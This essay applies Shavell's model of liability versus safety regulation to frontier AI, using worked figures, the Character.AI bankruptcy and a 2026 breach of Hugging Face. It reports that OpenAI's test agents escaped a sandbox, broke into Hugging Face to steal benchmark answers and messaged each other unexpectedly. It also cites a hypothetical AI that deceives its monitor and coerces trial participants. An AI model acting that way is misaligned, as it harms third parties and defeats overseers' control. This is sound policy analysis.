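# Shavell's Framework for Choosing Between Liability and Safety Regulation, Applied to Frontier AI

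## Shavell's 1984 argument and the model behind it

Societies control dangerous activities mainly through liability and safety regulation. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it happens, and injured people enforce it by suing. Safety regulation, or ex ante regulation, means requirements that apply before any harm occurs, such as standards, audits and licences. For example, a homeowner can use liability to sue the factory next door over a burst boiler, while regulation can require an inspector to check the boiler every spring.

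In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard Law School, set out how a society should choose between liability and safety regulation, and when it should use both. He was writing about ordinary accidents and environmental hazards. Lawmakers now face the same choice over frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and writers on that subject cite him. For instance, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the article in a discussion that concludes that tort liability is weakest as a way to govern the development of these models.

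### Liability rules and the right amount of care

Tort law lets injured people sue those who harmed them. It has two basic rules. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take such care. Negligence is the dominant rule, as Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents*, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives.

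"Care" here means any spending or effort that lowers the chance of an accident. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example in which an accident would cause a loss of 100. With no care, the probability of an accident is 15%, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, for a total cost of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%, for a total of 14. First-best care is the level that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. In this example it is moderate care, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

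An injurer that is not liable for accidents takes no care, because care would cost it money and save it nothing. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for accident losses as well as care, so its costs equal society's and it chooses moderate care. Negligence leads to the same choice if the court treats moderate care as reasonable, because an injurer that spends 3 on care then owes no damages, while one that spends nothing faces expected damages of 15.

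Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that under strict liability a court needs only to observe the harm, whereas under negligence it must also work out the best level of care and determine how much care the injurer took. Another weakness of negligence is that a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to do less of the dangerous activity.

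If injurers understand their risks, are always sued for the harm they cause and can always pay the damages, strict liability leads them to take the socially optimal level of care, and safety regulation is unnecessary. Shavell's 1984 argument concerns what happens when those conditions fail.

### The four determinants

Shavell identifies four considerations that affect the choice between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer will face suit, and what each method costs to run.

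In Shavell's argument, knowledge can favour either liability or regulation, depending on whether firms or regulators know more about the risk. A firm that understands its own plant better than any official will choose better precautions than the official could prescribe, provided it expects to pay for any harm it causes. That favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. But assessing some risks takes medical, epidemiological or ecological expertise, and a public agency may have more of it than firms do. The threat of a lawsuit does little to make a firm guard against a danger it doesn't know about, so those cases favour regulation.

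An injurer's inability to pay in full for the harm it might cause favors regulation over liability. Lawyers call such an injurer judgment-proof. A company with $1 million in assets that might cause $50 million of harm can lose only $1 million in court, so it will take only as much care as if the harm were $1 million. Shavell returned to this problem in later work, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which deals with frontier AI, notes that it affects large firms too. A safety requirement that a firm must meet before it starts work applies whether or not the firm could pay for a disaster.

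The chance of escaping suit also weakens an injurer's incentive to take care. Victims may be unable to trace a harm to its source, or may discover it only decades later. The harm may also be so widely spread that no single victim has enough at stake to hire a lawyer. Each possibility lowers the damages an injurer expects to pay. Shavell calls the weakening of incentives, whether from limited assets or from the chance of escaping suit, dilution of incentives.

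Liability tends to have lower administrative costs than regulation, because courts and lawyers are needed only after harm has occurred, while inspectors are paid whether or not anything goes wrong. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell reports estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Some regulations also cost little to check, such as a minimum smokestack height, which an official can verify from the street.

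Later users of the framework often omit this last consideration, administrative cost. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), about AI systems that provide legal services, cites Shavell for the point that young companies with little money will disregard liabilities larger than their assets. An older restatement, *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, included administrative cost and concluded that tort law may suit very improbable events better because it may be cheaper to run. The omission matters most for harms that are both rare and enormous. Their rarity makes standing inspection look expensive and their size makes liability look ineffective, so an analyst who considers only one of these has decided between regulation and liability in advance.

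### The companion model

Shavell wrote a mathematical treatment alongside the article, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), which covers every determinant except administrative cost. In the model, each party chooses how much to spend on care, x. The probability that the party causes an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, with diminishing returns. An accident does harm h, which differs between parties. Each party knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h varies across the population.

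First-best care for a given party is the x that minimises

x + p(x)h

In Shavell's model, care is at its optimal level when the last dollar spent on it reduces expected harm by one dollar. A party that could cause more harm should therefore spend more on care.

Now suppose the law relies on liability alone. Let q be the probability of suit, meaning the chance that a party faces a lawsuit for harm it has done, and let y be the party's assets. It can lose no more than the smaller of h and y, written min(h, y), and it loses that only if someone sues. So it chooses x to minimise

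x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

This is the first expression with q · min(h, y) in place of h. A party that could cause $100,000 of harm, has $60,000 of assets and has an even chance of escaping suit therefore takes the care that would be right for a harm of $30,000. Once h exceeds y, further increases in h do not lead the party to take more care.

Suppose instead that the law relies on regulation alone. The regulator cannot observe h, so it must set one standard, s, for everybody, and a party must meet the standard before it may operate. The best the regulator can do is minimise s + p(s)E(h), where E(h) is the average harm. The answer is the care that would be right for a party of average riskiness. Safer parties then spend too much and more dangerous ones too little. On the other hand, neither thin assets nor a low chance of suit makes any difference, since the requirement applies before anyone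 is hurt. (Shavell assumes full compliance, and remarks that imperfect enforcement would not change the analysis in an essential way.)

Whether regulation or liability does better then depends on which error costs more. Regulation does better when q or y is low enough, or when parties are so alike that one standard fits nearly all of them. Otherwise, liability does better.

Society can also use liability and regulation together, which is the case that most interests Shavell. A party must then meet the regulatory standard and remains liable for any harm it causes. It therefore takes the care the standard requires or the care that fear of lawsuits would produce, whichever is greater. The outcome depends on how much the incentives from liability are weakened.

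If every party is certain to be sued and can pay for the worst harm it might do, liability alone achieves first-best care, and the best regulatory standard is zero. If the chance of escaping suit or being unable to pay moderately weakens liability, using liability and regulation together works better than using either alone, and the regulator should set a lower standard than it would without liability. Under regulation alone, lowering the standard reduces everyone's care, but when liability also applies, the more dangerous parties already take more care than the standard requires because they fear being sued. Lowering the standard then reduces care only among the safer parties, whom a higher standard would overburden.

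Under heavy dilution, this no longer works, because the fear of suit is too weak to push even the most dangerous party above the standard. The regulator goes back to the standard it would have set without liability, and everyone meets it exactly. Liability then adds no incentive to take care beyond what regulation provides, though victims could still recover whatever money the injurer has.

### The numerical example

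Shavell illustrates this with a population of parties whose potential harms run from $10,000 to $100,000 in steps of $1,000, with equal numbers at each step. His formula for first-best care is 10 ln(0.1h). The accident function p(x) = e^(-0.1x) is a reconstruction from that formula, and it reproduces his figures. Setting the benefit of the last dollar of care, 0.1 · e^(-0.1x) · h, equal to 1 gives the formula. First-best care is $69.08 for the safest party and $92.10 for the most dangerous. A regulator working alone would set the standard at $86.12, the first-best care for the average harm of $55,000.

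Shavell tries three pairs of values for assets and the probability of suit. The standards under joint use in the table are his, and the other figures follow from the reconstructed function. Average total cost is the cost of care plus expected harm, per party. It would be $94.62 if everyone took first-best care, and it is $96.13 under regulation alone.

| Assets and probability of suit | Care by the party with $100,000 of potential harm, liability alone | Average total cost, liability alone | Best standard under joint use | Average total cost, joint use |
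|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $88.82 | $94.73 | $70 | $94.73 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $84.23 | $96.17 | $76 | $96.04 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $80.06 | $99.44 | $86.12 | $96.13 |

If assets are $80,000 and the chance of suit is 90%, liability is close to ideal, and the regulatory standard affects only parties whose potential harm is below about $13,000. If assets are $60,000 and the chance of suit is 50%, regulation alone is best and liability adds nothing.

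For the pair in between, $70,000 and 65%, Shavell reports that liability alone beats regulation alone, but the reconstruction puts regulation ahead by about five cents per party. Rounding in the original calculation might explain the difference. Either way, the two are nearly tied, and joint use beats both, as the theory predicts.

The care figures look reassuringly close together. Faced with $60,000 of assets and a 50% chance of suit, the most dangerous party cuts its spending from $92.10 to $80.06, a reduction of 13%. Its accidents do not rise by anything like 13%. At first-best care the accident probability is 10/h, and under liability it is 10/(q · min(h, y)). Dividing one by the other, dilution multiplies the probability of an accident by

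h / (q · min(h, y))

For this party, the multiplier is $100,000 divided by $30,000, or 3.3. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, the party's accident rate would be 1.4 times the first-best rate. With $70,000 and 65%, it would be 2.2 times. The formula holds for any accident function that declines exponentially, whatever the rate of decline. Other functions would give different multipliers, so the multiplier is a guide to how quickly accident rates can rise when harm exceeds assets.

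Shavell notes that when injurers are sued only with probability q, courts can restore the expected payment to the full harm, h, by awarding damages of h/q. An injurer that faces suit half the time would owe double the harm, but it may not have the money to pay. For an injurer with $60,000 of assets, doubling damages restores the full incentive for harms up to $30,000, restores part of the lost incentive for harms between $30,000 and $60,000, and has no effect for larger harms.

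Shavell models strict liability and says in a note that negligence would leave the character of his results essentially unaltered. That is true of the kind of result, but the difference in size can be large. A party that meets the court's standard under negligence owes nothing, which makes full care worthwhile even for a party with limited assets. On the reconstructed function, a party takes first-best care under negligence as long as its multiplier under strict liability would be below about 2.7. With assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of suit, every party does so. With $60,000 and 50%, all do except those with more than about $81,500 of potential harm. These results assume a court that can work out exactly how much each precaution would have reduced the risk, and real courts make mistakes.

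The example can be extended to include a rough administrative cost. In another note, Shavell assumes an average accident probability of about 0.0003 and a legal cost of $200 per accident, so liability costs about six cents a party to run. (The note gives 18 cents, which looks like an error.) Checking compliance with a standard would probably cost more, though Shavell allows that random checks could save a good deal. In the population with $60,000 and 50%, where regulation looks strongest, its advantage over liability is $3.31 a party. If inspection costs much more than that, liability is the better choice.

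### When the regulator knows something the parties do not

The model so far assumes that each party knows its own risk perfectly. Shavell then extends it by splitting the harm into h1 + h2. Each party knows h1, which depends on its own circumstances. Only the regulator knows h2, which is the same for everyone, so the parties have to guess it.

If h2 is larger than the parties estimate, they take too little care even without dilution, which reduces their care further. The regulator can correct for this by raising the standard as h2 rises. Regulation alone is best when h2 is far above the parties' estimate. When h2 is far below it, their overestimate already leads them to take more than enough care, so the regulator should impose no standard. Between these extremes, it is best to use both liability and regulation.

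In Shavell's numerical example, h1 ranges from $0 to $90,000, and h2 is $0, $10,000 or $20,000 with equal probability, so the parties expect h2 to be $10,000. Assets are $80,000 and the probability of suit is 90%. With regulation alone, the regulator would set standards of $84.12, $86.12 and $87.80 for the three values of h2, but liability alone would do better than any of them. When the two are used together, the best standard is $0 when h2 is $0, $70 when it is $10,000 and $81 when it is $20,000. In this example, even a regulator with private knowledge of a serious danger does best by setting a lower standard than it would alone and relying on liability to induce any further care.

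This particular case for regulation would disappear if the regulator told everyone what h2 is, because the parties would then include it in their own calculations. Shavell answers that some information about risk is too complex or technical to convey easily. That is plausible for some hazards and doubtful for others.

### Whether actual law follows the tests

Shavell thought the law at the time roughly matched what his tests would recommend. In his example, someone chops down a tree in the backyard and it lands on the neighbour's garage. No agency could know much about that tree and that garage. The person who cut down the tree can probably pay for the damage, and it is clear who caused it. Society leaves such accidents to tort law.

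Society heavily regulates risks such as nuclear accidents and widespread exposure to asbestos. The losses could exceed the assets of any firm responsible, and a victim of lung cancer may never learn whether the cause was the workplace, medical X-rays or neither. A regulator may also be better placed to assemble the expertise needed to assess the danger. Shavell observes that most risky activities are subject to both regulation and liability, that complying with a regulation does not generally protect a firm from tort liability, and that people tend to see regulatory requirements as minimums. These observations fit the model's result that a modest standard backed by liability is often best.

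Shavell offers the match tentatively, and rightly so, because he did not measure q or y for any industry and it is easy to find a fit with examples chosen after the fact. He also says that many things besides his four determinants shape the law, "notably, the pressures of interest groups", and that legislators often do not explicitly calculate costs and benefits. An industry's wishes may therefore explain why a rule exists or is missing.

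## Two harms of 2026: the Character.AI bankruptcy and the Hugging Face breach

In October 2026 Character.AI, a chatbot company that families had sued over the deaths of their children, filed for bankruptcy. Three months earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Both harms were small enough that courts could in principle handle them, so they are a fair test of liability.

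### The claims against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, often modelled on celebrities or fictional figures. In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families then sued, alleging that the chatbots had given their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report published by Egypt Independent, says the company agreed early in 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's.

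In May 2025, a federal court in Florida had refused to dismiss most of the claims in Garcia v. Character Technologies. At that stage, it declined to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech, and it let Garcia argue that the app was a defectively designed product. Her claims against Google also went ahead. But in a ruling of this kind, the court assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. The case settled before trial, so no jury decided whether Character.AI was responsible for the death.

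Escape from suit was not the main weakness of liability in the Character.AI case. A chatbot leaves a written record, and a parent who finds it knows which company to sue. But some parents will never look, and suicide rarely has a single cause, so the chance of suit was still well below certainty. A regulator had no knowledge that the company lacked. The company held the conversations, and after the lawsuits it added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats, precautions it could have taken earlier.

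### Whether the suits caused the bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026. This US bankruptcy procedure lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the treatment of its debts. Character.AI's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

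The accounts suggest that operating losses were the main cause of the bankruptcy. According to the chief executive's court declaration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its revenue from all sources had peaked at $5.3 million a month, so it was losing money even before it paid employees or lawyers. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company partly blamed legal costs but described a business that was unsustainable even without them. The lawsuits probably hastened the bankruptcy, but it is hard to argue that they caused it.

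Character.AI therefore differs from the usual judgment-proof injurer, because its assets were shrinking regardless of any harm it caused. Shavell's model treats assets as a fixed amount, y, but a court can collect only what remains when the case ends. By August 2026 the company was losing $8–9 million a month. Garcia's case took about 15 months to settle, and a company losing money at that rate would lose $120–135 million over 15 months. Character.AI listed only $50–100 million in assets when it went bankrupt. Managers who expect the company to run out of money before a judgment have little reason to fear one.

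### What is left for the families, and who else could pay

The two winning bids at the December auction roughly indicate how much creditors can share. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid for the platform at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. In early December the court had not yet approved either sale, and a hearing was due on the 7th and 8th.

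The bids total about $52 million, but the company had more than $50 million in debt when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The bankruptcy itself also costs money. People with injury claims generally rank as ordinary unsecured creditors, behind lenders with collateral and the professionals who handle the case. If juries awarded $10 million for each death, five awards would take almost everything the bids bring in, even with no other creditors. The company still faces private suits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, according to The News International, and it is not yet known what those families will receive.

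Claimants will probably be unable to recover from the buyers. The court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) relays a Wired report that Disney had asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could acquire technology without the legal trouble. Even if that second-hand account is wrong about Disney's motive, a sale on these terms could keep a product on the market under a new owner while leaving the claims against it with what remains of the old company.

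Victims have a better prospect of collecting from Google, which was a defendant in Garcia's case and joined the settlement. Character.AI's two founders came from Google and have since returned there. A solvent co-defendant can compensate victims whom the main injurer cannot pay, but it makes the product safer only if it has some control over the product's design. Future plaintiffs would also have to prove Google's part in the harm.

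Character.AI is therefore a real judgment-proof injurer, with qualifications. It could afford to settle a handful of cases, but not many more. It took more care after families sued, which a company with nothing to lose would not have done, although senators and state attorneys general were pressing it at the same time. By the end it was hardly a frontier AI developer, because it had moved from building its own foundation models to adapting models that other companies had released. Its failure is most relevant to thinly funded companies that build products on someone else's model.

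### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI has far more money than Character.AI had, and the harm it did in July 2026 was, on most accounts, modest. The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test ran in a "sandbox", an environment cut off from the internet, with certain safeguards switched off to measure what the models could really do. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did much of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes the break-in as an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the answers.

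There were earlier signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's report, the agents communicated with one another unexpectedly in May and caused an outage in an internal system in early July.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had not realised it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, when Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, relays that report and adds that OpenAI disclosed breaches of several more services on 28 July. In a heading in its own account, OpenAI says that it "detected the unexpected model behavior and investigated". This and the Reuters report could both be true, since a company can notice that its agents are misbehaving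 without knowing whose computers they have reached.

Only answers to the benchmark were reported stolen. Cross (2026) claims in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems. If that unconfirmed figure is right, the repairs were a much larger loss than the stolen answers.

OpenAI could pay for either, so its ability to pay was not a problem. It also knew more about this test than anyone outside the company could have, which would normally favour liability. But Shavell's model assumes that each party knows how much harm it might do, and for nearly a week OpenAI did not know that it had caused any harm.

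The clearest failure is in the probability of suit, q. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but could not name the attacker, and the public learned who it was from OpenAI. A less forthcoming developer, or one with poorer records, might never have been identified. Even after OpenAI came forward, a lawsuit was unlikely. The two companies presented themselves as partners in the response, and a case that needed expert evidence could easily cost more than the stolen answers were worth. On 29 July, Porcaro still described a court test of his theory as a future event. If only one such breach in four leads to a paid claim, a developer with unlimited money has the same weakened incentive to take care as one that is always sued but whose assets cover only a quarter of the harm.

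### Negligence and the malfunction doctrine

If Hugging Face did sue, it could have trouble recovering damages for negligence. Negligence law mainly protects people against bodily injury and property damage, and courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss. An AI model that enters a database and copies a file may do no tangible damage. A person who did the same thing could face prosecution and a suit for an intentional wrong, but the model is not a legal person, and its developer did not intend the break-in.

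Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes two changes to negligence law that would fill this gap. First, courts would widen the developer's duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Second, they would adopt a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability law, under which a driver whose new car's brakes fail may be able to reach a jury without identifying the faulty part. A plaintiff in a negligence case could then reach the jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless if the model's behaviour closely resembled an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly fell short of what people can legitimately expect of a safe product.

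Hugging Face would need both changes. A judge applying only the malfunction doctrine could still rule that OpenAI owed Hugging Face no duty to prevent a purely financial loss. If only the duty were widened, Hugging Face would have to show which precaution OpenAI had failed to take, and OpenAI would hold most of the evidence. Garcia would have gained mainly from the malfunction doctrine, since negligence law already covers deaths. Either plaintiff could still lose if the jury decided that the developer had taken reasonable care.

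OpenAI has published some of the evidence. A heading in its report states that the system-level guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. A plaintiff's lawyer would start with that statement. OpenAI could reply that it had switched safeguards off for a good reason, and the jury would have to decide whether monitoring could have stayed on without spoiling the test.

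### The case for strict liability

Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, thinks negligence is the wrong rule for such cases. He would have courts apply strict liability instead, as they do for explosives and other "ultrahazardous" activities, which remain seriously dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro argues that advanced AI qualifies because models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and no guardrail on them is perfect. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the customer using it might each be liable for all of the harm. Under strict liability, courts would not have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care requires. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, also questions whether negligence is adequate when reasonable care cannot remove the risk from AI agents.

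Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the ultrahazardous category for activities that threaten physical harm, which stolen data fits poorly. Courts would therefore have to expand strict liability to cover Hugging Face's loss, just as they would have to expand ordinary negligence. He also hopes that stiff financial penalties would lead to better safeguards, but strict liability by itself makes a company pay only for the harm it did, which is very little for a few benchmark answers.

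Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that some of a model's benefits go to people other than the developer. Suppose that releasing a model would bring society $100 million in benefits, of which the developer would earn $30 million, and would cause $40 million in expected harm even with reasonable care. The release would be worthwhile, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $10 million and would cancel it. Under negligence, the developer would go ahead. The argument is weaker if outsiders gain little. If the total benefit were only $35 million and the other figures stayed the same, negligence would allow a release that did more harm than good, and strict liability would stop it. Nobody has reliable figures like these for frontier models, which is one reason the dispute persists.

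Strict liability for the breach may lead to less safety testing by making it more expensive, and those tests produce knowledge that benefits people outside the company. But it would also give OpenAI a reason to take precautions that a court would never think to ask about, such as checking its internal systems more often for messages between agents.

Ramakrishnan also argues that tort liability of any kind gives developers less reason to investigate the dangers of their models or publish what they find, because they fear being sued. OpenAI's report illustrates the problem, since its heading about guardrails would help prove negligence. Strict liability would make that admission less damaging, because fault would no longer matter, but a developer would have just as much reason to hide that its agents were responsible, which Hugging Face did not know in July. Ramakrishnan calls liability after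 the event, used alone, "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and wants regulation before the event as well.

A better liability rule could therefore solve part of the problem in the Hugging Face case. A wider duty of care, with either the malfunction doctrine or strict liability, would give victims a claim once they knew whom to sue. But a duty to report incidents would do more to help identify the developer than any change in the standard of fault.

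For Character.AI, the determinant that failed was the ability to pay, so a stricter liability rule would do little. It would make claims easier to win without adding to the $52 million. It might even weaken the incentive to take care, because limited assets reduce that incentive more under strict liability than under negligence. Extending liability to a solvent partner such as Google would help more, if the partner could have made the product safer.

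## A catastrophe larger than the developer's assets

Suppose terrorists use an AI model to help design a pathogen, and a million people die. Economists usually value such a loss using the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation has used a value of more than $13 million in recent years. Even at $10 million, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, not counting survivors' illnesses or damage to the economy.

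Suppose also that the developer has a market value of $1.75 trillion. In Shavell's model, if risk falls exponentially as care rises, limited assets and a chance of escaping suit multiply the probability of an accident by h/(q · min(h, y)), where h is the harm, q is the probability of suit and y is the developer's assets. With $10 trillion of harm, $1.75 trillion of assets and certain suit, the multiplier is 5.7, so even a developer that understood the risk perfectly would leave the catastrophe almost six times as likely as it should be. With an even chance of escaping suit, the multiplier is more than 11.

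Victims might have less than an even chance of winning. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that they would have to connect the developer's conduct to the model's behaviour, and the model's behaviour to their injuries. Here the deaths also result from the terrorists' actions, and courts tend to excuse a defendant from harm that a third party caused through unforeseeable misuse. Developers' public warnings about misuse would help the victims show that it was foreseeable. But judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms simply because they think an enormous burden would be unfair.

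### What victims could collect and what owners could lose

Market value greatly overstates what the victims could collect. It reflects the profits investors expect, and most of those profits would disappear after a million deaths. Customers and staff would leave, and the government might shut the company down. The law normally protects shareholders' other wealth, so victims could reach only the company's own property, such as cash, computers, contracts and software, including the model involved. Lenders with collateral would be paid first. If $100 billion remained, each family would receive $100,000, or 1% of its loss.

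For incentives, though, market value does matter. The owners would lose it in the collapse whether or not any victim was paid, so they have a reason to avoid the catastrophe even if no court ever hears a case. This weakens the argument for relying on liability, because a lawsuit can take only what the disaster has left. In the example, the owners lose $1.65 trillion without any lawsuit, and liability adds at most $100 billion. Since they cannot lose more than $1.75 trillion by both routes together, 5.7 is the lowest the multiplier can be for a company of this size. (Managers may also fear prison, or their own deaths. The model leaves both out.)

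### Shavell's analysis of judgment-proof injurers

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) distinguishes two mistakes that limited assets encourage. His example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety once the plant is running. It may also build the plant when it should have built something else, because it compares the benefits with a possible loss of only $100 million.

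To illustrate the second mistake, suppose that releasing an AI model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of the million-death catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million, but the owners' expected loss is at most $17.5 million. If the release would earn the developer $50 million and benefit nobody else, the developer would go ahead, although society would be better off without the release.

Limited assets reduce care less under negligence than under strict liability, because negligence still induces full care as long as the multiplier is below about 2.7. For a developer worth $1.75 trillion and certain to face suit, strict liability induces full care against harms of up to $1.75 trillion, or 175,000 deaths, while negligence does so up to about $4.8 trillion, or 475,000 deaths. At a million deaths, the developer takes the same inadequate care under either rule.

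The choice between negligence and strict liability, the main subject of much of the writing on AI and tort law, therefore matters less for the largest harms. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would make developers pay for catastrophic harm regardless of fault or compliance with industry practice. Such a law would raise q by making suits easier to win, but it would not raise y, the developer's assets.

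### The dispute over punitive damages

Van der Merwe and his co-authors conclude that tort law should play a subsidiary role. It can fill the gap until the United States has meaningful regulation of frontier AI, and afterwards it can give developers a reason to comply with the rules and sometimes to exceed them. But it cannot make a company take proper care against harms larger than the company's worth, and they would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that this limit comes from current tort doctrine and that courts or legislatures could remove it.

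Weil agrees that nobody can collect compensation for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or stops the courts from working. He would make developers pay earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. They would then owe punitive damages on top of the victims' compensation.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, has trouble finding volunteers, and deceives or coerces people into taking part. It also deceives the weaker AI system meant to monitor it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, for a total of $10 million. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. Each participant therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages.

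These figures make the developer bear the whole expected cost only if every such deployment ends in a successful lawsuit. If the smaller accident is unlikely, the award has to be larger. Suppose a release carries a 1% chance of a $100 million accident, along with the 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. For a 1% chance of punitive damages to have the same expected cost, the award must be $10 billion. A company worth $1.75 trillion could pay $10 billion but not $10 trillion, so only the threat of the smaller award would work.

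American courts would currently refuse such an award. They generally require malice or recklessness before they allow punitive damages, and Weil concedes that plaintiffs could seldom prove either. The award would also be 100 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court held in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. Weil thinks state courts could drop the malice requirement themselves, but that legislation could do so sooner and more clearly. The limit on the ratio may be harder to change because it comes from the Constitution.

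The larger uncertainty is whether smaller accidents would come first. An AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous harm would produce no earlier lawsuits. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if developers expect few warnings before a catastrophe. If the chance of the smaller accident were 1 in 10,000, the award would have to be $1 trillion. Below about 1 in 17,500, the award would exceed the developer's market value, and the developer would again be judgment-proof. If the developer could pay only $100 billion, it would be judgment-proof at any chance below 1 in 1,000.

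Weil's other condition is that the precautions that prevent smaller accidents must also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose juries always award $10 billion after an accident of a certain kind. A precaution that halved the number of these accidents but not the risk of catastrophe would save the developer $50.5 million in expected damages but prevent only $500,000 of expected harm. One that halved the risk of catastrophe without affecting smaller accidents would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but the developer's expected damages would stay the same.

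Juries could correct this if they measured the risk of catastrophe accurately in each case. The award would then fall to $5 billion for a developer that had halved that risk, restoring the right incentive. So the scheme needs either precautions that work against both risks or juries that can tell a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 1 in 200,000 chance. Weil answers that regulators also have to estimate the danger, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. That is a fair reply, but a regulator that overestimates the risk tenfold may still require much the same tests, while a jury that makes the same error would award $100 billion.

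In an economic model by Chen and Hua, published in *The Economic Journal*, AI products can injure third parties in ordinary ways and also create a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. Making the developer pay more than the actual loss for ordinary accidents can discourage it from giving the product too much autonomy, which can benefit society even if it also reduces spending on research. If research reduces the AI's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right levels of both autonomy and research. But if research has to target the extreme risk specifically, no liability rule is fully efficient, and regulation that limits that risk can do better.

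The model therefore supports Weil's position for some precautions and his opponents' position for others. Better monitoring of AI agents might prevent both a fraudulent clinical trial and something much worse. Removing knowledge of dangerous pathogens from an AI model would prevent few everyday accidents, so damages for those accidents give developers little reason to do it.

Weil also argues that liability encourages developers to look for new precautions. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so a regulator cannot prescribe measures that would work, but a developer that expects to pay for the risk has a reason to find them. He limits this claim to strict liability, since negligence requires only precautions already established. This is the best argument for his scheme, and it holds even if juries' damages awards are only roughly right.

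### Developers close to ruin

A developer worth $1.75 trillion could pay a $10 billion award, but the same award would ruin a smaller one, and a company that expects to be ruined may gamble. Suppose a developer with $8 billion of assets has caused the $100 million accident and expects to owe $10.1 billion, which would leave its owners with nothing. While the case continues, the managers could release another model, which has a 10% chance of earning $20 billion and a 90% chance of earning nothing and causing $5 billion of harm. The expected harm of $4.5 billion is more than twice the expected earnings of $2 billion. But the owners would keep $17.9 billion if the release succeeded and would lose nothing further if it failed.

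Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability probably gives developers worse incentives than negligence when insolvency is near. Under negligence, a careful developer at least isn't ruined by an accident that reasonable care could not have prevented. Weil's punitive damages would apply under either rule, so their size would have to account for developers much poorer than the leaders, which could become reckless if faced with an award meant to make a large company careful.

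### Compulsory insurance

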